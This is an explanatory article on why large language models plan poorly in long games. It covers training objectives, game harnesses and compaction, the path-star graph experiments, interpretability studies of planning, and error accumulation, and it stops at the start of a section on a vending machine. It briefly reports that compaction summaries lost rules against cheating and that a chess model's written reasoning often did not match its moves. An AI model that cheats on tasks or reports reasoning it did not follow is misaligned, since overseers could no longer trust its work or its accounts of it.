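# Long-term planning by large language models in games of many turns

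## How a language model plays a long game

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. To play a game, a model receives a description of the position from other software and replies with a move. Long-term planning means choosing that move for the results it will bring many moves later. Researchers have studied it in board games, video games, simulated businesses and negotiations. Games suit this research because they have fixed rules and a clear score, and experimenters can make them as long as they need.

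The *horizon* of a decision is how many steps ahead a player has to consider its consequences. *Lookahead* means working out what moves will follow before choosing the present one. *Myopic play* means choosing the largest immediate gain and giving up a larger gain later.

Language models have a reputation for choosing single moves sensibly but playing long games badly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve very hard problems in one go but, on a task of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done. Two months after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, an unforgiving dungeon game, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns (Kenny, *An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). Understanding this record requires knowing how a model chooses a move.

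### From predicting text to choosing moves

Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. In *next-token training*, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. In symbols, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text. *RLP* (2025), which proposes a change to this method, traces it to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and still calls it the standard one.

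During this training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, not from its own guesses. This is called *teacher forcing*. A model learning from chess records therefore always continues from the players' actual moves and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

The training objective doesn't refer to winning. It rewards predicting a loser's blunder as much as predicting the winner's best move. Some researchers have made a nearly mathematical argument that such training can fail to teach lookahead at all, but it can certainly produce decent moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which wrote its next chess move without writing out any reasoning first, played at an estimated Elo rating of about 1700, the level of a solid club player.

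Developers then usually train the model further on labelled examples of the behaviour they want, and then apply *reinforcement learning*, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to reward. The model produces an output o, which receives a reward r(o), and training raises the average reward. The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences or, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains, from a simple rule that checks the output against a known answer. A game already has such a rule, because the program that runs it determines who won.

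Adding reinforcement learning after next-token training can make a large difference. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports an experiment with small models trained from scratch to tell whether a string of 50 bits has an odd or even number of ones. When the training text contained few long worked solutions, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on new strings, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results.

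A reward that comes only at the end of a game creates the problem of *credit assignment*, or determining which earlier decisions caused the result. Some training algorithms learn to estimate how promising each intermediate point was. Others, as Dionisopoulos and colleagues note, apply the final reward equally to the whole output, so a blunder in a won game is reinforced as much as the move that won it, and it takes many games to distinguish the two.

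Reinforcement learning also produced the *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can build on its earlier steps. In a game, it can look ahead by writing down candidate moves and likely replies, then comparing them.

A plausible written plan is weak evidence that the model followed it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to play chess. When they first taught it to name the single best move and then applied reinforcement learning, it played well, but its written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. When they instead started by teaching it sequences of four to six good moves by the two sides, it played about as well and its reasoning did match its moves.

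### One turn of play

A model cannot see a board or move a piece by itself, so software called a *harness* shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The puzzle environment *Witness* (2026) has a typical harness, in which a turn runs as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the current board, drawn in text characters with a key to the symbols. It adds the previous action and its effect, the outcomes of recent attempts, and the model's own notes on what the rules seem to be.
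2. The model writes an analysis in ordinary language.
3. It adds to its notes, deletes from them or leaves them alone, and names up to 16 actions. If it names none, the harness makes one random move in its place.
4. The game carries out the actions and returns a new position, and the harness starts again at step 1.

Details of format matter more than one might expect. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training models, the prompt instructs the model to reason at any length and then end with exactly one action in a marked form, and only that action reaches the game. The prompt also tells the model to trust the current observation over its memory.

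That instruction is there because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next except the text (or images) sent back to it. The *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits how much can be sent. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a board of 64 by 64 cells takes about 4,000 tokens when written out as numbers. Most of its tests used a window of 200,000 tokens, which fifty such boards would fill, leaving no room for the model's reasoning.

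Long games therefore depend on two ways of carrying information forward, notes and *compaction*. For notes, the harness of Han and colleagues gives the model a guide file for lasting lessons about the game and a working file for the current situation. Compaction replaces a long record of play with a summary that fits the window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that the software typically triggers compaction when the text fills 90 to 95% of the window, and that the model then continues from its summary alone.

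Studies disagree about how much compaction loses. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in web research, programming and office work that agents had solved in three runs out of three before compaction. After compaction, the average success rate was 56.7%. Salle and colleagues, however, found that two models with million-token context windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about the same on long programming and research tasks whether compaction came early or late. But in one set of tasks, the first summary already left out about a third of the rules against cheating. Their explanation is that an agent can re-read its own files but cannot recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation. The same should hold in games. The harness will show the board again next turn, but it will not repeat a promise that a rival made on turn 12, or the reason for an investment,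 unless the model wrote it down.

For the same reason, a game score measures a model and its harness together. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on six video games, using a harness whose parts the experimenter can switch on and off. In the paper's May 2025 version, 40% of runs without the harness did no better than random play, while 86.7% of runs with it beat random play.

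The effect was just as large in late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small visual games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls and used compaction.

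The loop of reading, reasoning, acting and noting can now run for a very long time. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of a Google model finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 605 deaths. Each move was a short program, such as one that walks to a spot and mines the iron nearby, and the game returned a few lines of text describing what had happened. The agents wrote 2,783 of these programs. Their instructions were to save to memory whatever had to survive a compaction.

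### The skills involved

A bad result in a long game can come from several quite different failures, and the final score does not tell them apart.

The model has to know the rules and do *state tracking*, which means keeping a correct record of the game's position as it changes. A harness that prints the full board every turn does much of this tracking for the model, but the model must still track facts the board doesn't show. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition for agents that play social and strategic games, some models acted on outdated information about who was still in the game.

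Lookahead depends on both skills, because a player who gets the next position wrong will get the later ones wrong too. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) watched language agents play Four in a Row, in which pieces drop to the lowest free cell of a column. The agents could talk about an immediate win or a necessary block and still miscalculate where the piece would land.

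A player can't look ahead to the end of a long game, so it also has to estimate the value of the positions where it stops looking. A beginner at Othello tends to get this wrong by playing the move that flips the most discs, which looks like progress but may leave the player with fewer options later and give good squares to the opponent. Guo and colleagues use this as their standard example of a greedy trap.

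When a game has other players, the language model also has to work out what they know and want, especially if they can bargain or lie. It has to do credit assignment itself, too. If it loses on turn 80 because of a mistake on turn 15, it has to trace the loss back to that mistake, or it will repeat it in the next game. It also has to stick to its plan. The agents in the study by Guo and colleagues stored sound principles in their notes, such as checking for threats, but did not consistently apply them when they picked a move.

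### How a game engine does it

Superhuman chess programs handle most of this by explicit *tree search*. From the current position, the engine generates the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies, down to some depth. It scores each final position and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. A move that wins a pawn but lets the opponent win a queen gets a low score, so the engine rejects it. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the choice.

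The numbers come from an evaluation function, which people can write by hand or a network can learn. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, used a hand-written function built from expert chess concepts until August 2020, when Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced a learned alternative. The learned function raised Stockfish's rating by more than 80 Elo points in tests, with the same search as before. A better evaluation function can also replace some of the searching. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined only 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

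For puzzles without an opponent, the counterpart is a *classical planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from a formal description of a problem. In both cases a human has supplied the exact rules, and the software always keeps an accurate record of the current state.

A language model has no such machinery built in. Kelly (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says that models narrow down the moves worth considering through pattern recognition and something like intuition, much as people do. This fits how their written reasoning looks, but the chess experiment above is a reason not to take that reasoning at face value. The contrast is also less sharp than it used to be, because developers can attach a search program to a model, as Meta did with Cicero, its system for the negotiation game Diplomacy. A model that is allowed to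 run code can also write the search itself. In one ARC-AGI-3 setup, ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write a maze solver, add combat rules to it and then model the moving guards.

### A game of banking and building

A small ten-turn game can show how a short planning horizon lowers a player's score. The player's income starts at 2. On each turn, the player either banks the income as points or builds, which scores nothing but permanently raises the income by 1.

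Always banking gives 10 × 2 = 20 points. A player who builds for the first k turns and then banks has an income of 2 + k for the remaining 10 − k turns, and scores (2 + k)(10 − k). One more turn of building changes this total by 7 − 2k, which is positive up to k = 3 and negative from k = 4. The best plan is therefore to build four times and then bank six times, for 6 × 6 = 36 points. The order matters, since banking six times and then building four times gives only 12 points.

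Now suppose the player counts only the next few turns. Over three turns, banking throughout gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and building first gives 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so the player has no reason to build. Over four turns, banking gives 8 and building first gives 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so one extra turn of lookahead makes building the better opening move.

The general rule is that building costs the present income and returns one point on each later turn, so it looks worthwhile only if the player counts more later turns than its present income. As income grows, the player has to look further ahead to see the point of building again. If it repeats the calculation every turn and banks whenever there is a tie, its final score depends on its lookahead like this:

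| Turns counted, including the present one | Times it builds | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 6 | 3 | 35 |
| 7 or more | 4 | 36 |

An engine would try all 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves. A language model has to find the best sequence by learned habit, by written calculation or by writing a program, and then follow it for all ten turns. A model that works out the right plan on turn 1 but builds only once, because it loses track of the reason for building, will score 27, the same as a player who could see only four turns ahead.

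Researchers disagree about why language models play long games badly. One explanation is that learning to predict the next token doesn't teach a model to weigh what a move will bring many turns later. Another is that the model can find a good plan but carries it out unreliably, because slips, lost information and abandoned intentions accumulate over a long run. A third is that the model lacks practice or tools, and that the same kind of model would play well with reinforcement learning on long games, better memory and access to search. All three can be true of the same model. Its training may leave it poor at looking ahead, it may lose further points by miscounting the turns, and it may improve at both with practice and a file of notes.

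## First view: next-token training does not teach lookahead

The first explanation is that the training objective is at fault. A model can predict most text well by following local patterns, so training may never teach it how an early choice depends on a distant goal. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents the most careful version of this argument. It introduces a very easy planning puzzle and reports that models trained in the standard way could only guess at the answer.

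### What the objective rewards

Next-token training raises the sum of the log probabilities of the correct tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every token has the same weight in this sum, whether it determines the whole answer or only continues it. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens (teacher forcing), so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones.

In the game of banking and building, a model can do well on this objective without planning. Suppose it learns from records of perfect play in many versions of the game, with different starting incomes and lengths. In the ten-turn version above, perfect play is to build four times and then bank six times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous move gets eight of the ten moves right. It needs lookahead only for the opening move and the switch to banking on turn 5, but those two moves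 decide the game's score.

Under the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Defenders of next-token training can therefore argue that a perfect next-token predictor of expert play would itself play like an expert, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this.

Good prediction can also require knowledge. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) gives the example of a geometry proof that breaks off just before the name of a point. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point comes next. An Anthropic researcher gives a smaller example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. A model that answers "An astronomer" has to choose "an" over "a" before it reaches the noun, so looking one word ahead already helps it predict accurately.

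Lookahead would therefore often improve a model's predictions. The dispute is about whether training finds it.

### A graph with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle uses a *path-star graph*, in which several arms, each a chain of nodes, extend from a central start node. The goal is at the end of one arm. The model receives all the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the nodes on the path from the start to the goal.

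Suppose a graph has two arms, 4 → 9 → 2 → 7 and 4 → 3 → 8 → 5, with 4 as the start and 5 as the goal. The model might receive the connections in the order 8→5, 4→9, 2→7, 3→8, 9→2, 4→3. The correct answer is 4, 3, 8, 5. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. Only 8 leads to 5, and only 3 leads to 8, so the first step from 4 must be to 3.

During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier nodes each time it predicts the next one:

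| Node to predict | Correct nodes already shown | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Tracing the path back from the goal |
| 8 | 4, 3 | Finding the one connection that starts at 3 |
| 5 | 4, 3, 8 | Finding the one connection that starts at 8 |

After the first step, a simple lookup is enough. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

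The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. Once the model predicts the later nodes by lookup, only the first node provides a training signal for learning the backward route. To predict that node, the model has to chain several backward steps correctly. If one step is wrong, its prediction is no better than a guess, so training has no partial success to build on. If each of l steps could be any of C operations, the model may have to search through about Cˡ combinations.

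The experiments used a small transformer (the standard design for language models) trained from scratch, the older OpenAI model GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with d arms, accuracy was about 1/d, the same as random guessing. The three models scored between 19% and 20% with five arms and about 49% with two.

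Two further tests support the proposed mechanism. When given a random first node, the models almost always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. When the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, all three solved the five-arm graphs almost perfectly, so the task was within their capacity even though standard training had not led them to the solution.

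This failure differs from errors that accumulate during play, which the second view covers. A model with a 1% chance of getting each token wrong has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, even if it has learned the right plan. On the path-star graph, the model goes wrong at the first step. When given the correct first node, the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes. In a graph this small, an outside checker could reject wrong arms until the model produced the right one, but the checker would then be doing the planning.

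Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They suspect that stories do, because an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare it, while a model that already sees those scenes can predict the twist fairly easily. Chess records might have a similar effect. Once a record shows a queen sacrifice, the checkmate that follows may be easy to predict, even though the hard part was seeing it before giving up the queen. But game records contain decisions at many distances from the end, and later experiments suggest that this variety matters.

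### Making the graph learnable

Researchers have since found many ways to teach models the path-star task, some of which change what the model has to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer tokens in the input with blanks, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 large learned most of the graphs this way but failed when the arms were 20 nodes long, and the smaller models mostly failed.

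In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) also solved the task by training a model to fill in a randomly hidden share of each text, from none to all of it. Adding reversed copies of the training text to ordinary next-token training did not help, and accuracy stayed at 49% with two arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversal probably worked because their models also answered in reverse.

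Another method keeps next-token training but changes the training text. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took about half of the training examples and copied a later part of the path to a point before the first choice, as a preview between special markers. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, then solved short graphs even when it wrote its answer in the normal order, without a preview. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, it still guessed unless it first wrote its own preview, which raised its accuracy to 91%.

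*Multi-token prediction* trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that predicting only one extra token was enough to solve graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained the standard way stayed at 50% accuracy, however much data they were given.

| Change | Arms | Accuracy with standard training | Accuracy with the change |
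|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written backwards (Bachmann and Nagarajan, GPT-2 large) | 5 | 19% | 99.6% |
| Answer blanked out in the input (Bachmann and Nagarajan, GPT-2 large) | 5 | 19% | 99% |
| Random parts of the text hidden (Kitouni and colleagues) | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Two tokens predicted at once (Huang and colleagues) | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Later nodes copied forward (Thankaraj and colleagues) | 5 | 20% | 100% |

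Huang and colleagues also give the clearest theory in favour of the first view. They analyse the smallest case, in which each of two arms has one node between the start and the end. The prompt finishes with the goal and then the start, and the model must write the middle node next. A simplified two-layer transformer can do this. Its first layer fetches the token one place back, which is the goal. Its second layer finds the goal in the list of connections and returns the node written just before it.

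Standard training moves the network away from this solution, even though the network could represent it. At first, the untrained second layer averages over all positions. The position one place back holds the goal, which is never the right next token, so training teaches the first layer to use other positions. Adding a second output, trained to predict the token after next, corrects this. That token is the goal, which is always one place back, so the first layer learns to fetch it, and the second layer can then learn its part. Huang and colleagues prove both results, though only for this simplified network and tiny graph.

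Their other experiments give the first view less support. When a graph branches at every node, the model can never find the next step by lookup alone, so every step of the answer teaches it something about planning. Models given standard next-token training did start to learn on these graphs, and they improved with more data and larger size, although multi-token prediction usually stayed ahead. Its advantage also depended heavily on the puzzle. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the best multi-token version scored 87%, against 10% for standard training. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, it scored 65%, against 60% for standard training.

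The most direct reply is *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025). Frydenlund confirmed that small transformers fail on the original task, even with nine nodes, then showed that slight changes to the training data make it learnable. One change was to make the target a random node on the correct arm instead of always the last one. Another was to mix arms of different lengths. Both changes keep next-token training and teacher forcing, and leave the lookup shortcut available. Frydenlund argues that the easier examples teach the backward steps separately. When the target is two nodes away, the model only has to learn a short chain, which it can extend later.

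Frydenlund also argues that the difficulty lies in rebuilding a chain from a shuffled list rather than in planning. In one experiment, the models first had to write down the first and last node of every arm, in pairs. This involves no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The models could list the first nodes and the last nodes but could not match them up. Frydenlund's argument is a fair objection to treating the puzzle as a pure test of planning. But following a chain of consequences is also a large part of lookahead in games, so a model that can't learn to do it would still have trouble looking ahead.

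None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the experiments used at most five arms and 15 nodes. The results disprove the claim that next-token training cannot teach this task, but they do not show that it teaches search on a useful scale.

Model size matters too. In a supplementary test by Thankaraj and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B solved the short graphs with two and five arms perfectly after plain next-token training, with no rearranged text. It still performed at chance on graphs with twenty arms, or with two arms of ten nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed that a pretrained model might succeed, since its earlier training might already have taught it some of the necessary steps.

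These experiments show that the training objective is a cause of the failure on this puzzle, because changing the objective alone can fix it. The failure also depends on the data and the model. Work on better objectives continues in *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), which lets a model run several internal steps before it outputs a token and trains those steps to match the tokens that come next. This method beat standard training on mazes and Sudoku.

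### Retrieving plans or constructing them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". When someone asks for a plan, the model produces text that resembles the plans in its training data. This may well work for a familiar problem, but constructing a plan requires checking that every action is possible when its turn comes and that no action undoes an earlier one. Text that resembles a plan may fail either check.

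Kambhampati's group tests this idea by taking a simple problem about stacking blocks and replacing the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. The logic stays the same, so a classical planner does just as well, but a model that relies on resemblance to its training text should do worse. The results, from a set of tests called PlanBench, are discussed with the other evidence on long written plans.

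The path-star result supports this view because standard training failed to teach the models to construct a path. The graphs have random labels, so remembering earlier paths can't help. But the result also complicates the view, because 200,000 examples of the same kind of graph should have been enough if unfamiliarity were the whole problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point against a related argument, by McCoy and colleagues, that performance depends on how often a task appears in the training data.

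The retrieval argument is hard to refute from behaviour alone. Whenever a model succeeds, a sceptic can say that its training data must have included something similar, and outsiders rarely know what the data contained. Examining the computation inside the model is a more direct test.

### Planning inside networks

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not left the search for a rhyme until the end of the line.

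The researchers then changed this activity to test whether it affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted the activity for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It also changed the earlier words to lead up to the new ending. This is good evidence that the model had chosen the final word in advance and was writing towards it, which is difficult to describe as mere retrieval of a similar line.

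The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The plan also covered only a single line, and no opponent could interfere with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished commercial product, so the experiment can't show which stage of training taught it to plan.

Later studies looked for the same ability in open-weight models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also shape the words leading up to it. Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a model can write a predictable sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

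Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest usually chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off its internal activity for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an", so it was planning one word ahead.

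The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. Changing their rhyme-related activity at the end of the first line could change the final rhyme, but the words in between did not clearly lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead. They also suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves prediction. This is consistent with part of Kambhampati's argument, since such a model could plan well in familiar kinds of text and badly elsewhere.

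*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting signs of planning for rhymes, including effects on the words leading up to the rhyme, across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two studies measure those effects differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports the link with model size. In larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, information about the coming rhyme is concentrated around the line break, whereas in general text, information about future words fades steadily with distance.

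The evidence for lookahead in a board game comes from a chess network rather than a language model. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied how the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, chooses moves without tree search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of future moves also affected the network's choice unusually strongly.

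A network can therefore learn to do some lookahead internally. But Leela is not a language model, and it learned from games in which tree search had already found good moves, so its training targets contained the results of lookahead. The human games in a language model's training data provide far weaker guidance.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The first view considers only next-token training, but current models usually go through reinforcement learning as well, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest puts more pressure on a model to plan. Next-token training uses teacher forcing, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still gets the correct "an" as its next input, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake.

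Rewarding the final answer may not be enough by itself to teach lookahead. On a path-star graph, the reward indicates whether the model's first node was right, which is no more information than the correct answer provides. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained to predict only the first node still failed.

Letting the model write before it answers should help more. It can write down the goal, then the node before it, then the node before that, until it reaches the start. Every step is then an easy lookup, as in the reversed version of the task that the models learned almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for working this way without anyone supplying the steps. The earlier experiment on odd and even strings of bits, in which reinforcement learning improved small models' results, is consistent with this. Frydenlund notes that researchers have shown the odd-or-even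 problem to be a form of the path-star task.

The first stage of training is also changing. Huang and colleagues report that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have adopted multi-token prediction, so we can no longer assume that a new model was trained only to predict the next token.

As of late 2026, the case against next-token training rests mainly on small models and artificial puzzles. The largest model in these path-star experiments had three billion parameters, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning. The case is strongest for models that must name a move immediately, as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did at chess, and much weaker for reasoning models that have learned to work backwards from a goal in writing. GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win shows that a language model can overcome whatever gaps next-token training leaves, at least in a game where it can write out its reasoning before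 it moves.

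## Second view: models can plan but do not carry plans out reliably

On the second view, a current model usually knows, or can work out, what a good player would do, but it loses long games because it does not reliably do the right thing hundreds of times in a row. An example is the player in the game of banking and building who finds the best plan but loses track of it after building once.

Unlike the first view, this one predicts that a small gain in reliability on each step would greatly lengthen the games a model can play, even if its ability to plan did not improve.

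### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The probability of finishing is then pⁿ. The model succeeds half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, or n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning against language models in a March 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time). He argued that if every token has a small chance of going wrong, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail.

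Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% increases that length from 69 steps to 138, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point.

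The usual reply to LeCun is that a model can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them before they do lasting harm, the risk per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). A model that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine mistakes out of ten can therefore last as many steps as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none. How much repair helps depends on the game. If a harness prints the whole board every turn, a model that has misremembered where a piece stands can correct itself, but it can't take back a move that gave away its queen.

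The formula also assumes that p stays the same from the first step to the last, which Sinha and colleagues found to be wrong.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the dictionary held all the knowledge the model needed.

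In one experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the model started well above that, so its accuracy was falling as the run went on.

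The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, which were that the model's input was getting longer and that it contained more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measuring accuracy on turn 100. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so length alone lowers it somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more wrong answers. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones.

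Larger models overcame only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. The proposed explanation is that models are trained to predict the next token, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The first two explanations therefore overlap here, since next-token training may be one reason a model executes badly.

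Written reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and because the model works on each turn afresh, without seeing its reasoning from earlier turns.

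Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When asked to add up several words at once and answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed with more than six words. With reasoning, the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of September 2025.

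Simpler fixes worked less well. When the researchers told models to recheck the previous total on each turn, some improved at first, but the checking filled the context window and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped more. That works for a running total, because the last figure contains all the information needed, but not for a game in which a rival's early promise still matters.

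Adding numbers is much simpler than playing a game, and each turn has only one right answer. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, looked like self-conditioning. They admit that deciding which steps were mistakes is subjective on these tasks.

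### Knowing the right move and not making it

Models sometimes fail even when they have made no earlier mistake and know the right move. The standard examples come from BALROG, a collection of games that Davide Paglieri and colleagues released in 2024. In NetHack, models of that time often left the dungeon by the first staircase, which ends the game. When asked separately, they correctly said that leaving would be fatal. They also knew that rotten food could kill a character, but their characters still often died from eating it. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing" gap. By September 2026, it had narrowed enough for GPT-6 Astra to win NetHack.

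Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the gap in the internal activity of three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B every round, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses at random with fixed odds. The model's choices don't affect those odds, so it doesn't need to look ahead. It only has to estimate the odds from earlier rounds and pick the action that scores more points on average.

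The researchers trained a simple statistical readout, called a *probe*, to estimate the opponent's odds from the model's internal activity just before it chose. They also asked the model to state its estimate in words. Across the three games, which included a form of poker and a hidden-identity game, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones for four of the five hidden facts tested.

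They then calculated what the model would have earned if it had chosen the best action given the probe's estimate. This would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. For Llama, acting on the estimate would have captured 96% of the available improvement, while its own choices got it only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play.

This is good evidence that a model can hold useful information and fail to act on it. It is less clear how to fix that. When the researchers wrote the decoded estimate into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot, but their scores did not consistently improve.

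The estimates themselves also got worse over time. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 20%. Each A should multiply the odds in favour of the first type by four. Early in the game, the models' internal estimates moved by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round 10 the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value. The record was still short at that point, so a full context window can't be the reason.

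Part of the trouble in this study, then, was forming the belief rather than acting on it. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results describe their immediate reactions. Reasoning models that work out the odds in writing may do much better.

### The vending machine

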